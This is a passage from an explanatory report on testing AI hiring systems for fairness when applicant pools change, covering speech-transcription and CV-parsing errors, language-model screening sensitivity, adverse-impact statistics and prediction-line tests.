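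Li and colleagues compared this rule with an ordinary model that selects the applicants with the highest predictions. They trained both on the company's interviews from 2016 and 2017, then applied them to the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. They let each model select as many people as the recruiters had, and retrained both after every 100 applicants.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Ordinary model | Bonus model |
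|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9% | 4% | 24% |
| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviews leading to a hire | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The ordinary model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic people among those selected, while the bonus model more than doubled it. The company was much more likely to hire people chosen by either model than people chosen by the recruiters.

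The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the recruiters did not interview many of the people the models chose. The researchers used the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. If recruiters had interviewed one in 20 similar applicants, the researchers counted each one they interviewed as 20. This is reasonable only if the recruiters had no useful information missing from the data. The recruiters had never met the applicants and worked from almost the same CV information as the models.

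The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check this assumption. Candidates chosen by the strictest recruiters were no more likely to get the job than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters could not spot hidden strengths. Li and colleagues also compared the models using only applicants who had interviews, whose outcomes did not need to be estimated. When the ordinary model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed, the company hired 17% to 19% of the applicants the ordinary model ranked higher and 5% to 7% of those the recruiter model ranked higher. The results for the bonus model were similar.

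### Costs and objections

On these estimates, exploring with the bonus model would produce about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than using the ordinary model, and each interview takes skilled staff away from other work. When the researchers tracked the difference over time, it was not statistically significant, and it had almost vanished by the end of the period.

The bonus helps most when a group changes. In a simulation, Li and colleagues gradually raised the hiring chances of Black applicants until every one of them would have got the job. The bonus model soon began to select them. The ordinary model learned much more slowly because it rarely chose a Black applicant and so got little data that could correct its mistake. When they simulated a decline in quality instead, the bonus model selected far fewer minority applicants.

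The bonus rewards unusual features of any kind, so it does not always help the groups an employer has in mind. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data, the share of Black and Hispanic people selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9%. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, and without this common trait in the data, Asian applicants' education and work histories made them look more unusual.

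The study also never ran the system live. The models could learn only from people whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. If the bonus model selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. That slows learning, and it would mislead the model if those five were stronger than the rest in ways the data did not record.

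A larger concern is that "quality" here means the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. The models therefore learned to choose applicants who would satisfy the company's interviewers, including any prejudices those interviewers had. There was too little data on performance ratings and promotions to settle whether the models chose better workers. Among 180 employees with ratings, those whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get the top rating. The models' scores were positively related to ratings or promotions in some comparisons and not clearly related in others.

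*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) shows how biased ratings can defeat this kind of bonus rule. In its model, people rate candidates like themselves more highly, and each new hire joins the committee that rates the next candidates. In one simulation, two groups have true success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and each group's rating is its success rate multiplied by its share of past hires. If the weaker group accounts for 80% of past hires, its rating is 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8), while the stronger group's is 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2). A bonus rule can then settle on the weaker group, and every further hire from that group raises its rating.

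This could happen at a company like the one Li and colleagues studied. Its interviewers included people the candidate would work under, and they graded candidates on "cultural fit" among other things. If the interviewers were prejudiced, more interviews would not correct that prejudice.

Faw and colleagues recommend hiring from each group in turn until one is clearly worse. With equal shares of hires, the ratings in the simulation would be 0.2 and 0.3, which puts the groups in the right order. Faw and colleagues prove that this method is close to the best possible in their model if the series of hires is long enough. During this comparison, the employer has to keep hiring from groups that may turn out to be weaker.

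Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing firms that hire from a group with few records, and ending the subsidy once firms have enough data to learn from the ordinary variety of applicants. They also analyse the Rooney Rule, which requires an employer to interview at least one minority finalist for each job. An interview can reveal strengths that a biased prediction missed, but the reserved place may exclude a stronger majority candidate. They find that this drawback is smaller if the rule is temporary.

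## When the system misreads the applicant

An employer learns little from interviewing more people from an unfamiliar group if the software gets their words wrong. Before a model can score applicants, other software has to turn their responses and work history into data, such as a transcript, a list of jobs and dates, or the results of a timed test. Developers also designed that software for particular kinds of people, or trained it on data from them. Someone unlike those people can give an excellent answer and still get a low score because the scoring model receives an inaccurate version of it.

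### From a recording to a score

HireVue gets its transcripts from Rev.ai, another company's speech recognition product, and uses a language model and a scoring formula to turn them into scores. According to HireVue, Rev.ai was trained on more than 50,000 hours of human-transcribed speech in a range of dialects and accents. HireVue does not list the accents or give the hours for each.

Speech recognition software estimates which words most likely produced a sound. If nearly everyone in its training data pronounces "ship" and "sheep" differently and an applicant does not, the software has to rely on the surrounding words to tell the two apart. A dialect can make this harder, because the surrounding words may also follow a pattern that was rare in the data. When someone stutters, the software may write down repeated syllables as extra words. It also tends to make more errors for people with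 aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke.

HireVue tells employers that its interview models do not consider accent, because "scoring operates on text only". This is true of the language model and the scoring formula, but an accent can change the text they receive. In the 2022 edition of its explainability statement, HireVue gave an example in which saying "team" raised an applicant's teamwork score. An applicant whose "team" was transcribed as "theme" could have lost that credit. The newer models use each word's context, which may help with a single error but also lets an error affect how the model treats the words around it.

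Errors can also make an answer too short to score. Sheard describes a late 2020 audit which found that some answers to HireVue's questions had too little content to score meaningfully. HireVue then found that minority candidates more often gave such answers, for example "I don't know". Those answers really were short, but missing words in a transcript could presumably push a longer answer below the minimum too. The auditors also advised HireVue to investigate possible bias against different accents, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

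### HireVue's error rates

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. HireVue tested Rev.ai against other services before adopting it and has published these results:

| Speakers | Rev.ai | Other services | Rev.ai errors in a 150-word answer | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, average | under 10% | 15–25% | under 15 | 2022 and 2025 |
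| Canadian accent | 12% | 17% | 18 | 2022 |
| People from China | 22% | 45% | 33 | 2022 |
| White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants | 7–10% | 15–30% | 11–15 | 2025 |

The 2022 edition put the rate for speakers from other countries at 12% to 22%, depending on the country. At the upper end, more than one word in five is wrong, missing or added. HireVue estimates that human transcribers have an error rate of 5% to 10%.

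HireVue dropped the country figures from the 2025 edition and reports there only that Rev.ai made fewer errors than other services for native and non-native speakers. The 2026 guide gives a single average for English, "below 10%". An employer therefore can't tell whether the 22% has fallen.

The newer figures for ethnic groups do not resolve this question. Suppose 90% of Asian applicants in a test grew up speaking English and have an error rate of 8%, while the other 10% have an error rate of 22%. The group's average would be 9.4%, which is within HireVue's published range.

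HireVue (2025) nevertheless advertises "near-human accuracy on a variety of accents and dialects". That may be right for many accents, but 22% is more than double the upper estimate for human transcribers. When two recruiters in Sheard's study asked their vendors about accents, the vendors reassured them but offered no evidence, one saying its system was "really good at understanding accents".

The evaluator also has to check which speech system a product uses. HireVue's AI Interviewer, which holds a conversation with the applicant, uses transcription from ElevenLabs, so the Rev.ai figures do not apply to it. The AI Interviewer can also score English proficiency from pronunciation and fluency, and an accent can then affect the score directly.

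Even an accurate word error rate doesn't show how much each error matters. If the software drops "not" from "I did not miss a deadline", the meaning is reversed, while dropping "a" leaves it unchanged, yet each counts as one error in six words.

### Newer speech models

The best-known evidence of unequal transcription is now old. According to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five systems from Amazon, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Apple had an average error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for White ones. Stanford News (2020) reported the researchers' conclusion that people with regional and non-native accents could face similar problems.

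*Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tested whether larger models and more data have closed these gaps. It covered 16 speech models released between 2021 and 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, and used eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used for their own tests. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

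The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English against standard American English. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the model that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap had begun to widen again by the end of the period, and the newest model, which Meta released in November 2025, was back at the set's historical average of 9.2 points.

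Metzger and colleagues trace the problem partly to how developers test their models. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations described in the developers' technical reports took any account of different accents. A developer will notice at once if a new model gets worse at standard American English, but may miss a decline for other speakers. From one system to the next, the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points.

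These gaps are for the worst-served accent in each set, so most speakers would face smaller ones. But most of the recordings were of people reading aloud, which probably understates the problem for interviews, since the gap for some recent models was about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech. Metzger and colleagues did not test Rev.ai, which can do well on non-native speech, or any model from 2026. An employer therefore has reason to test its own system, but can't use their results to replace HireVue's figure.

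### When worse transcripts leave scores unchanged

Differences in transcription accuracy between groups do not necessarily lead to differences in their scores. In *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024) transcribed mock video interviews from two samples, of 1,014 and 414 people, using one human and four automatic methods. They compared people who spoke English as a second language with other speakers, people of colour, and Black people separately, with White people, and men with women. The commercial services showed significant bias in nearly all comparisons, though its size varied between services.

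Hickman and colleagues then trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript. They checked whether the models' scores followed the observed scores, which the models were meant to reproduce, less closely for one group than for another. They also checked whether the models widened the gap between the groups' average scores. For example, if second-language speakers averaged 0.2 points below other speakers in the observed scores and 0.5 points below in a model's scores, the model would have widened the gap by 0.3 points. They found no meaningful bias in the scores with either check.

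A large gap in transcription accuracy can lead to a much smaller gap in scores, and one probable reason is that people repeat themselves. Suppose a teamwork score depends on whether "team" appears in the transcript, and the software mishears each word independently, 10% of the time for one applicant and 22% for another. If each applicant says "team" once, their chances of losing credit differ by 12 percentage points. If each says it three times, the chance that the software misses all three is 0.1% for the first applicant and about 1% for the second, a difference of about 1 point.

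Many transcription errors also involve words that hardly affect the score, and some happen to raise it. A model trained on automatic transcripts can even adapt to their errors. If the transcription software often writes "theme" when second-language speakers say "team", the model can learn to treat "theme" as a sign of teamwork too.

These safeguards are weaker for a new group. Repetition does not help if the software makes the same mistake on a word every time, which is quite possible with an accent. It also does little for people who give short answers. A model can learn that "theme" means "team" only if its training data included speakers for whom the software made that mistake. Hickman and colleagues trained each model on the kind of transcript it would later score. HireVue, by contrast, removed answers with audio problems from its training data.

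Transcription errors can also cause concept shift. Garbled transcripts may have come mostly from rambling answers in the training population, but in the new pool they may come from clear answers in an unfamiliar accent, so the same text predicts different job performance.

Averages and correlations can also conceal harm to individuals. Suppose that, with perfect transcripts, a group's scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the cut-off is 85. Transcription errors add 8 points to the scores of a random half of the group and take 8 points from the rest:

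| | Perfect transcripts | Transcripts with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | – | 0 |
| Correlation with the scores from perfect transcripts | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Recommended, per 100 applicants | 15 | 15 |
| Of the 15 who should pass, number recommended | 15 | 11 |

Four qualified applicants lose their places to four unqualified ones. The average and the selection rate stay the same, and the correlation barely changes. But if the system transcribes another group perfectly, it recommends all of that group's qualified applicants and only 73% of this group's, so it fails equal opportunity.

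### Transcripts in front of recruiters

Transcription errors can also mislead people. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers rated speakers lower when the subtitles contained errors. The researchers showed the same videos with either the original Indian-accented audio or an AI-generated American voice, which kept the speaker's appearance and the content of the talk the same. The errors lowered ratings about equally for both accents.

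Speakers with unfamiliar accents can be penalized more overall even when each error carries the same penalty, because more errors are made with their speech. The researchers point out that this could make it harder for them to find work. The artificial voice used in the study may also have hidden a difference in how viewers treat the two accents, since an earlier study with real speakers found one. The videos showed talks, not job interviews, so the size of the effect on recruiters is uncertain.

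Transcription errors still matter when employers switch off automatic scoring but keep the transcripts. A recruiter can correct an error by listening to the recording, but one who only skims the text may take it for the applicant's own mistake. Some applicants already expect to lose out. One person quoted in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI-run interviews, found the experience more frustrating because they thought their accent could be the biggest barrier to getting the job.

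### Unfamiliar CVs

CVs go through a similar conversion. Software extracts the text from a file and may sort it into fields such as employer, job title and dates. Suppose an applicant from India lists a job from 01/02/2024 to 01/11/2024, meaning 1 February to 1 November. Software that expects American dates will read this as 2 to 11 January and record nine days of experience instead of nine months. Software may also run the columns of a two-column CV together and attach the dates to the wrong jobs.

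In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much presentation alone can affect a language model's decisions. They created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified fictional candidates for each of 17 occupations. They produced five versions of each candidate's CV: one with ordinary bullet points, one that was wordier, one written in paragraphs, one polished in the style of AI writing, and one jumbled the way text extraction can jumble a page. An automatic check rejected five of the 510 versions for failing to preserve the original evidence.

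Each model scored every CV separately. The researchers then compared the scores of two candidates for the same occupation, first with both CVs in the original style and then with both in another. If candidate A scored 70 and candidate B scored 66 with bullet points, but A scored 64 and B scored 65 with paragraphs, the decision had flipped from A to B.

Across six small open models, between 28.5% and 45.6% of decisions flipped. Llama 3.1 8B, the best at recognising stronger candidates, gave them the higher score in 78% of pairs, yet 30% of its decisions flipped. For Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers broke the results down by type of change:

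| Change to both CVs | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Jumbled layout | 47% |
| AI-style polish | 40% |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | 38% |
| Wordier text | 25% |

Chen and Xiao treat this order as illustrative, because the model did not clearly beat simple keyword matching at recognising stronger candidates.

A flip is not always a mistake, since the new decision may be the right one. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so a tie that became a one-point lead counted as a flip. The models are also much weaker than today's best, which may well be more consistent.

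In another respect, the test was easier than real screening because both CVs in a pair changed style together, whereas an applicant with an unusual foreign layout competes against people with standard ones. The flip rate shows that presentation affects decisions, but not whether an unusual layout lowers an applicant's score.

### Foreign grades and disability

Software can also extract a fact correctly but apply the wrong scale to it. German universities grade from 1.0, the best mark, to 5.0, a fail. A filter that requires a grade average of at least 3.5 would reject an outstanding German graduate with 1.3 and accept one who had barely passed with 4.0. Unlike prejudice against foreign universities, this error can be fixed by converting the grade, without changing the scoring model.

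Tests can misread people with disabilities in a similar way. Participants in Sheard's study suggested that scoring the speed of a written test might measure physical ability instead of the skill the employer wants. If a hand injury slows an applicant's typing, the system records a slow answer no matter how well they know the material.

*Using selection tests to hire autistic employees* compared autistic and neurotypical people on personality questionnaires, tests of general mental ability, and tests that ask how someone would handle situations at work. Autistic respondents scored lower on average on all three. The personality questionnaires also had low reliability for autistic respondents, meaning they did not measure traits consistently, so some of the difference in personality scores may come from the questionnaires. The gap on the tests about work situations remained after the researchers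 controlled for age, gender, mental ability and personality, but the study cannot show whether those scores predict worse performance at work.

The researchers call their results preliminary, and the tests did not use AI scoring. The problem could still carry over to an AI system that learns from such tests. HireVue, for example, fitted its games to the results of traditional cognitive tests. If a traditional test understates some people's ability, a game that accurately reproduces its results will understate it too.

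### Comparing automatic and human transcripts

When new applicants receive low interview scores, the cause may be a bad transcript or a scoring model that handles their words badly. To find out which, the evaluator can score the same answers from human transcripts:

1. Draw a random sample of recorded answers from the new applicants and another from the employer's usual applicants.
2. Have people who know the accents transcribe the answers word for word, without correcting the grammar.
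3. Run the automatic and human transcripts through the same scoring model.
4. Have trained raters score the human transcripts without hearing the recordings, so that a prejudice about accents cannot affect their ratings.

The invented results below show how to interpret the comparison:

| Average score out of 100 | Usual applicants | New applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, automatic transcripts | 60 | 48 | 12 |
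| Model, human transcripts | 61 | 57 | 4 |
| Raters, human transcripts | 61 | 61 | 0 |

Better transcripts reduce the gap from 12 points to 4, so misreading accounts for 8 points. The raters see no difference between the groups, which suggests that the other 4 points come from the scoring model. If the raters had also scored the new applicants 4 points lower, the evaluator would need evidence of how people perform in the job to tell whether the difference was real or a bias that the raters and the model share.

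The usual applicants serve as a control, because human transcripts may differ from automatic ones in punctuation and in how they record hesitations, and this can change everyone's score. With human transcripts, the usual applicants' scores rose by 1 point and the new applicants' scores rose by 9. The 8-point difference is due to misreading.

A sample of 100 people in each group can be enough for the comparison. If the change in an individual's score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, small enough to detect an effect of 8. The evaluator should also count how many people cross the cut-off in each direction, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

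Cultural differences in how applicants speak can affect their scores even when the transcript is correct. One recruiter told Sheard that some candidates describe their work as "awesome" or "fantastic", while others from a different background say "good" or "I liked it". A model that rewards enthusiasm would score these answers differently. This difference would be part of the remaining 4 points in the table.

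The employer needs the vendor's cooperation because it has to submit its own transcripts to the scoring model. If the vendor refuses but provides the automatic transcripts, the employer can compare them with the recordings and calculate a word error rate for each accent. That would show whether the software transcribes some applicants less accurately but, as Hickman and colleagues' results show, not how much the errors lower their scores.

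The same method works for CVs. The evaluator copies the facts by hand into a standard layout, converts dates and grades, and scores the CV again. If the score rises, the original presentation or the system's conversion of it caused at least part of the low score. If the score stays low, the evaluator needs to examine how the model treats the facts themselves.

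## Testing the system on the new applicants

An evaluator can compare selection rates across groups as soon as the system has scored the new applicants. Measuring accuracy takes longer, because the employer has to hire some of them and see how they perform. The evaluator can then check whether the same score predicts the same performance in every group. An employer that has to decide sooner can still test whether the system identifies relevant applications, and estimate how much selection rates might differ between groups.

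### Selection rates and chance

In US practice, a selection procedure has adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to put down to chance. For the second condition, Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the system really recommended both groups at the same rate, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

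Suppose a system recommends 50% of group A and 35% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. Whether this passes as chance depends on the number of applicants:

| Applicants in each group | z | Significant | Chance that the test detects a true gap of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | No | 21% |
| 100 | 2.1 | Yes | 57% |
| 170 | 2.8 | Yes | 80% |

With 30 applicants per group, the difference is 15 recommendations against 10 or 11. A test will then probably find "no significant difference" even if the system has a serious disparity. Adding applicants from the larger group hardly helps. With 1,000 people from A and 30 from B, z is still only 1.6. This imbalance is common with a new applicant pool, where the employer may have years of data on its usual applicants and a few dozen applications from everyone else.

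In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants per group, rates of 50% and 48.5% give a z of 2.1, although the impact ratio is 0.97. The 0.8 threshold keeps such small gaps from counting as adverse impact.

### Why each job needs its own test

Combining several jobs gives the evaluator more applicants, but it can hide large gaps. In this invented example, 100 people from each group apply for each job:

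| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Job 2 | 40% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Both jobs together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Both gaps are statistically significant, with z above 4 in each job, but they disappear when the jobs are combined. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

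Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job's model recommends 80% of applicants from each group and another's recommends 40%. If 150 members of group A apply for the first job and 50 for the second, while 50 members of group B apply for the first and 150 for the second, the overall rates are 70% for A and 50% for B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.71, even though each model recommends both groups at the same rate.

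The same applies to figures from a vendor's other clients. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, and the city's official example calculation appears to combine data from different positions and employers.

### The pymetrics models

The vendor pymetrics could train a model on as few as 50 current employees, and it aimed to remove bias from each model before using it on applicants. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

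The company's own researchers then examined how its models treated real applicants and found no group below the 0.8 line. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) gives their figures for 60 models, 26 employers and about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with White candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. Because these are averages, the ratios for some positions could be well below 0.8.

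Bommasani and colleagues reached the same result when they combined all positions in their larger dataset. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, for Black applicants. They then tested each position separately, leaving out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions combined | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
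| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had used the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Anyone who tests 772 positions will find some significant gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the positions by p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal, from smallest to largest. It then finds the last p-value that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank ÷ 772 and counts every gap up to that point as significant. On average, no more than 5% of the gaps counted should be false alarms. The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on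 Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82 (10.6%). An evaluator who tests a single gap in one job does not need this correction.

Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the gaps. Only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures cover just eight and ten positions.

Analyzing race and sex together revealed more adverse impact than analyzing sex alone. The models had an adverse impact on women as a whole in fewer than 2% of positions, but on Black women in 8.5%. That 8.5% of positions received 44% of Black women's applications.

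Around 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect the true number of positions with adverse impact to be higher, since missing data kept many positions out of the analysis. But the rates could be too high or too low if the people who reported their race played the games differently from those who did not.

The study does not establish that distribution shift caused the gaps. A model that passed a fairness check on one set of people may have failed on applicants who differed from them. Alternatively, 50 employees may have been too few to produce a stable model, or the groups may have differed in traits that matter for the job. Distinguishing these explanations would require each model's impact ratio on the data pymetrics used to check it, and a comparison of the people in that data with the later applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics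 developed its models. They also had no measure of validity or applicant quality, so nobody can tell from their data how many of the 11,513 additional applications came from people who would have done the job well.

### Accuracy against outcomes

A gap in selection rates is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the scores are wrong. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, define bias as systematic error that affects groups differently. By that definition, a measurement of height is not biased just because it shows that men are taller on average than women. They treat fairness as a separate, subjective judgement about how a measurement is made and used, so people can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether it is fair.

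To find out whether the scores are wrong, the evaluator needs to know how some of the new applicants perform on the job. The employer can run a trial in which the system scores everyone but recruiters decide without seeing the scores. The employer then hires some people the system would have rejected. The managers who later rate the new hires should not see the scores either, because the scores could influence their ratings.

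Suppose an employer hires 100 of its usual applicants and 100 people from the new pool in such a trial:

| | Usual applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 100 | 100 |
| System would have recommended | 60 | 60 |
| Good performers | 60 | 60 |
| Good performers it would have recommended | 48 (80%) | 36 (60%) |
| Weak performers it would have recommended | 12 (30%) | 24 (60%) |

The impact ratio is 1.00, but the recommendation is worthless for distinguishing good from weak performers among the new applicants, because the system would have recommended both at the same rate. The system also fails equal opportunity, since it would have recommended 80% of good performers in one group and 60% in the other. The same z-test gives 2.4 for that difference, using n = 60 per group because the test includes only good performers.

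If scores and performance ratings are on a continuous scale, the evaluator can calculate the correlation between them in each group. Comparing the groups reliably takes more people than employers often expect. If the sample correlations are 0.30 in one group and 0.10 in the other, the difference is statistically significant only if each group has at least about 180 people.

The correlation also depends on how the employer chose the people it hired. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.30 with performance among all applicants, and both follow a normal distribution. If the employer hires only the top half by score, the correlation among recruits falls to about 0.19. If it hires only the top tenth, the correlation falls to about 0.13, because the recruits have similar scores and their performance differs mainly for other reasons. If an employer hired the top half of one group and the top tenth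 of another, the score would appear less valid for the second group even if it worked equally well for both. Hiding the scores from recruiters during a trial reduces this problem but does not remove it, since recruiters may favour the same qualities as the system.

None of these calculations can correct a prejudiced performance rating. Booth and colleagues recommend training raters to use a common standard, using a diverse panel, monitoring how well the raters agree, and removing unreliable raters. Where the job produces a direct measure, such as the number of faults a technician repairs, the evaluator can compare it with the ratings. If managers rate one group lower than another for the same output, the ratings are a poor test of the system.

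### One prediction line for everyone

Personnel psychologists have a standard test of whether a score means the same thing in different groups. It comes from T. Anne Cleary, who in 1968 examined how well test scores predicted the college grades of Black and White students. The evaluator fits this equation to the people hired:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

"Group" is 0 for members of A and 1 for members of B. For A, the equation is a line with starting point b₀ and slope b₁. B's line differs from A's by b₂ in its starting point and b₃ in its slope. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the two groups have the same line, and people with the same score perform equally well on average whichever group they belong to.

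If b₃ is zero and b₂ is positive, members of B perform better than members of A with the same score, so using the same cut-off for both groups underrates B. In the earlier example of parents returning to work, b₂ would be 2, although the impact ratio was exactly 1.

When the slopes differ, the direction of the error depends on the score. Suppose performance is 20 + 0.6 × score in A and 35 + 0.3 × score in B:

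| Score | Expected performance in A | Expected performance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 44 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 62 | 56 |

The system underrates members of B compared with members of A at a cut-off of 30, but overrates them at a cut-off of 70. The evaluator should therefore compare the two lines at the cut-off the employer intends to use.

The number of people from the new pool limits this test too. Suppose members of B perform 4 points better than members of A with the same score, the groups have similar scores, and individual performance varies around each line with a standard deviation of 10. With 500 people from A and 20 from B, the expected z for the difference is only 1.8. The employer needs about 100 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

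Equal lines can be falsely reassuring. If the system underrates B by 5 points and managers also rate B's work 5 points too low, the errors cancel and the lines coincide. The lines also coincide when a score predicts nothing and both groups perform equally well on average, because both lines are then flat at the same height. The accuracy check therefore has to come before Cleary's test.

The lines can also differ because of random error in the score, even when the score measures ability in the same way for everyone. Suppose performance equals ability, and 70% of the variation in scores within each group comes from ability and the rest from random error. Average ability is 50 in A and 40 in B. A high score is then partly luck, and more so in the group with the lower average. The best prediction of performance is 0.7 × score + 0.3 × the group's average. At a score of 60, this gives 57 for A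 and 54 for B. On this test, the system would appear to overrate B by 3 points, although two people of equal ability have the same chance of any given score. A more reliable score would shrink the difference.

The people hired may not represent the applicant pool, either. If recruiters held B to a higher standard on qualities that nobody recorded, the selective labels problem can make the system appear to underrate B. An evaluator who finds two different lines should ask how the employer chose these people before concluding that the scores are at fault.

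### How far a gap could grow

Some employers want an assurance before the new applicants even apply. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived upper limits on how unfair a model can become when its population changes by no more than a known amount. For two groups under covariate shift, their limit on the difference in selection rates is:

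new gap ≤ old gap + √(s₁(1 − s₁) × V₁) + √(s₂(1 − s₂) × V₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the groups' selection rates in the old population, and V₁ and V₂ measure how much the mix of applications changes in each group. Each kind of application has a ratio, its frequency in the new pool divided by its frequency in the old one, and V is the variance of these ratios across the old population. If the mix stays the same, every ratio is 1 and V is 0.

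In the earlier call centre, the model recommends everyone with customer service experience. The old gap is 0, because 80% of both men and women have experience, but the women's share falls to 40% in the new pool. Experienced women are therefore half as common as before, and inexperienced women are three times as common:

V for women = 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)² + 0.2 × (3 − 1)² = 1

For men, V is 0. The limit on the new gap is √(0.8 × 0.2 × 1) = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. This equals the true gap, since the model recommends 80% of men and 40% of women.

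The limit is rarely so precise. Suppose that 10% of women in the old pool and 50% in the new one live in a certain district, that the model ignores where they live, and that it is unrelated to their experience. The true gap is still 40 points, but V rises to about 4.6 and the limit to 85 points. With many features, the limit can easily exceed 100 points, which makes it useless to the employer.

For label shift, the limit depends on how much the share of qualified people changes in each group:

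new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over both groups of (change in qualified share × difference between the selection rates of qualified and unqualified people)

If the qualified share changes by up to 10 points in each group, and the system recommends 80% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified ones, the gap between the groups' recommendation rates can grow by up to 10 points. The worse a system is at telling qualified people from unqualified ones, the less the gap can grow. A system that tossed a coin would recommend both at the same rate, so its gap could not grow at all. Equal opportunity is fully preserved under label shift, because the system still recommends the same share of each group's qualified people.

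These limits are reliable only if their assumptions hold. Someone has to know the largest change that could occur, which is hard when the employer has never recruited from the new pool. The shift within each group must also be purely covariate shift or purely label shift, and Chen and colleagues say that combining the two formulas does not cover a mixture. The first formula concerns only who receives a recommendation, so it does not account for the same application now predicting different job performance.

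Chen and colleagues tested these upper limits using models that predict income from about 1.6 million US census records, not hiring systems. When they moved models between states, the limit on selection rates was useful only at some cut-offs. When they moved models from 2014 to 2018, the limit was higher than the real change but of the same order of magnitude. Once the new applications have arrived, the employer can measure the gap directly instead of relying on an upper limit.

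### Can the screener recognise a relevant CV?

An employer using a general language model can test the model's competence before hiring anyone. In mid-2025, Webster tested 13 models on the free versions of eight AI platforms, using three fictional CVs. One candidate was highly qualified for a finance director's job, one was well qualified for a job in human resources, and one was underqualified for a senior post in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters ranked the candidates in that order.

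The first experiment was a standard name test. Webster put names typical of Black, Hispanic and White men and women on each CV and compared the scores with those for the same CV without a name. Grok 3 looked almost perfectly neutral. For finance and human resources, it gave every group the same average score as the nameless CVs.

In the second experiment, Webster submitted each nameless CV for all three jobs, so that three pairings were right and six were wrong. These were the scores for the human resources job:

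| CV submitted | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud prevention | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

The match between CV and job accounted for 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none of the variation in Grok 3's. A screener that gives nearly everyone about 90 will treat all groups alike, which Webster calls the illusion of neutrality. Grok 3 did respond to some differences between CVs, since all 13 models gave the three CVs significantly different scores when each was submitted for its own job, but it failed to judge relevance. The models are over a year old and the test used only three CVs, so the test is more useful as a method employers can copy than as a guide to today's products.

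Webster also tested two CVs from service industry workers against the finance job. One was well written, and the other used finance terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing a conversation about working capital. Neither candidate had relevant experience, but some models gave a much higher score to the one with the jargon.

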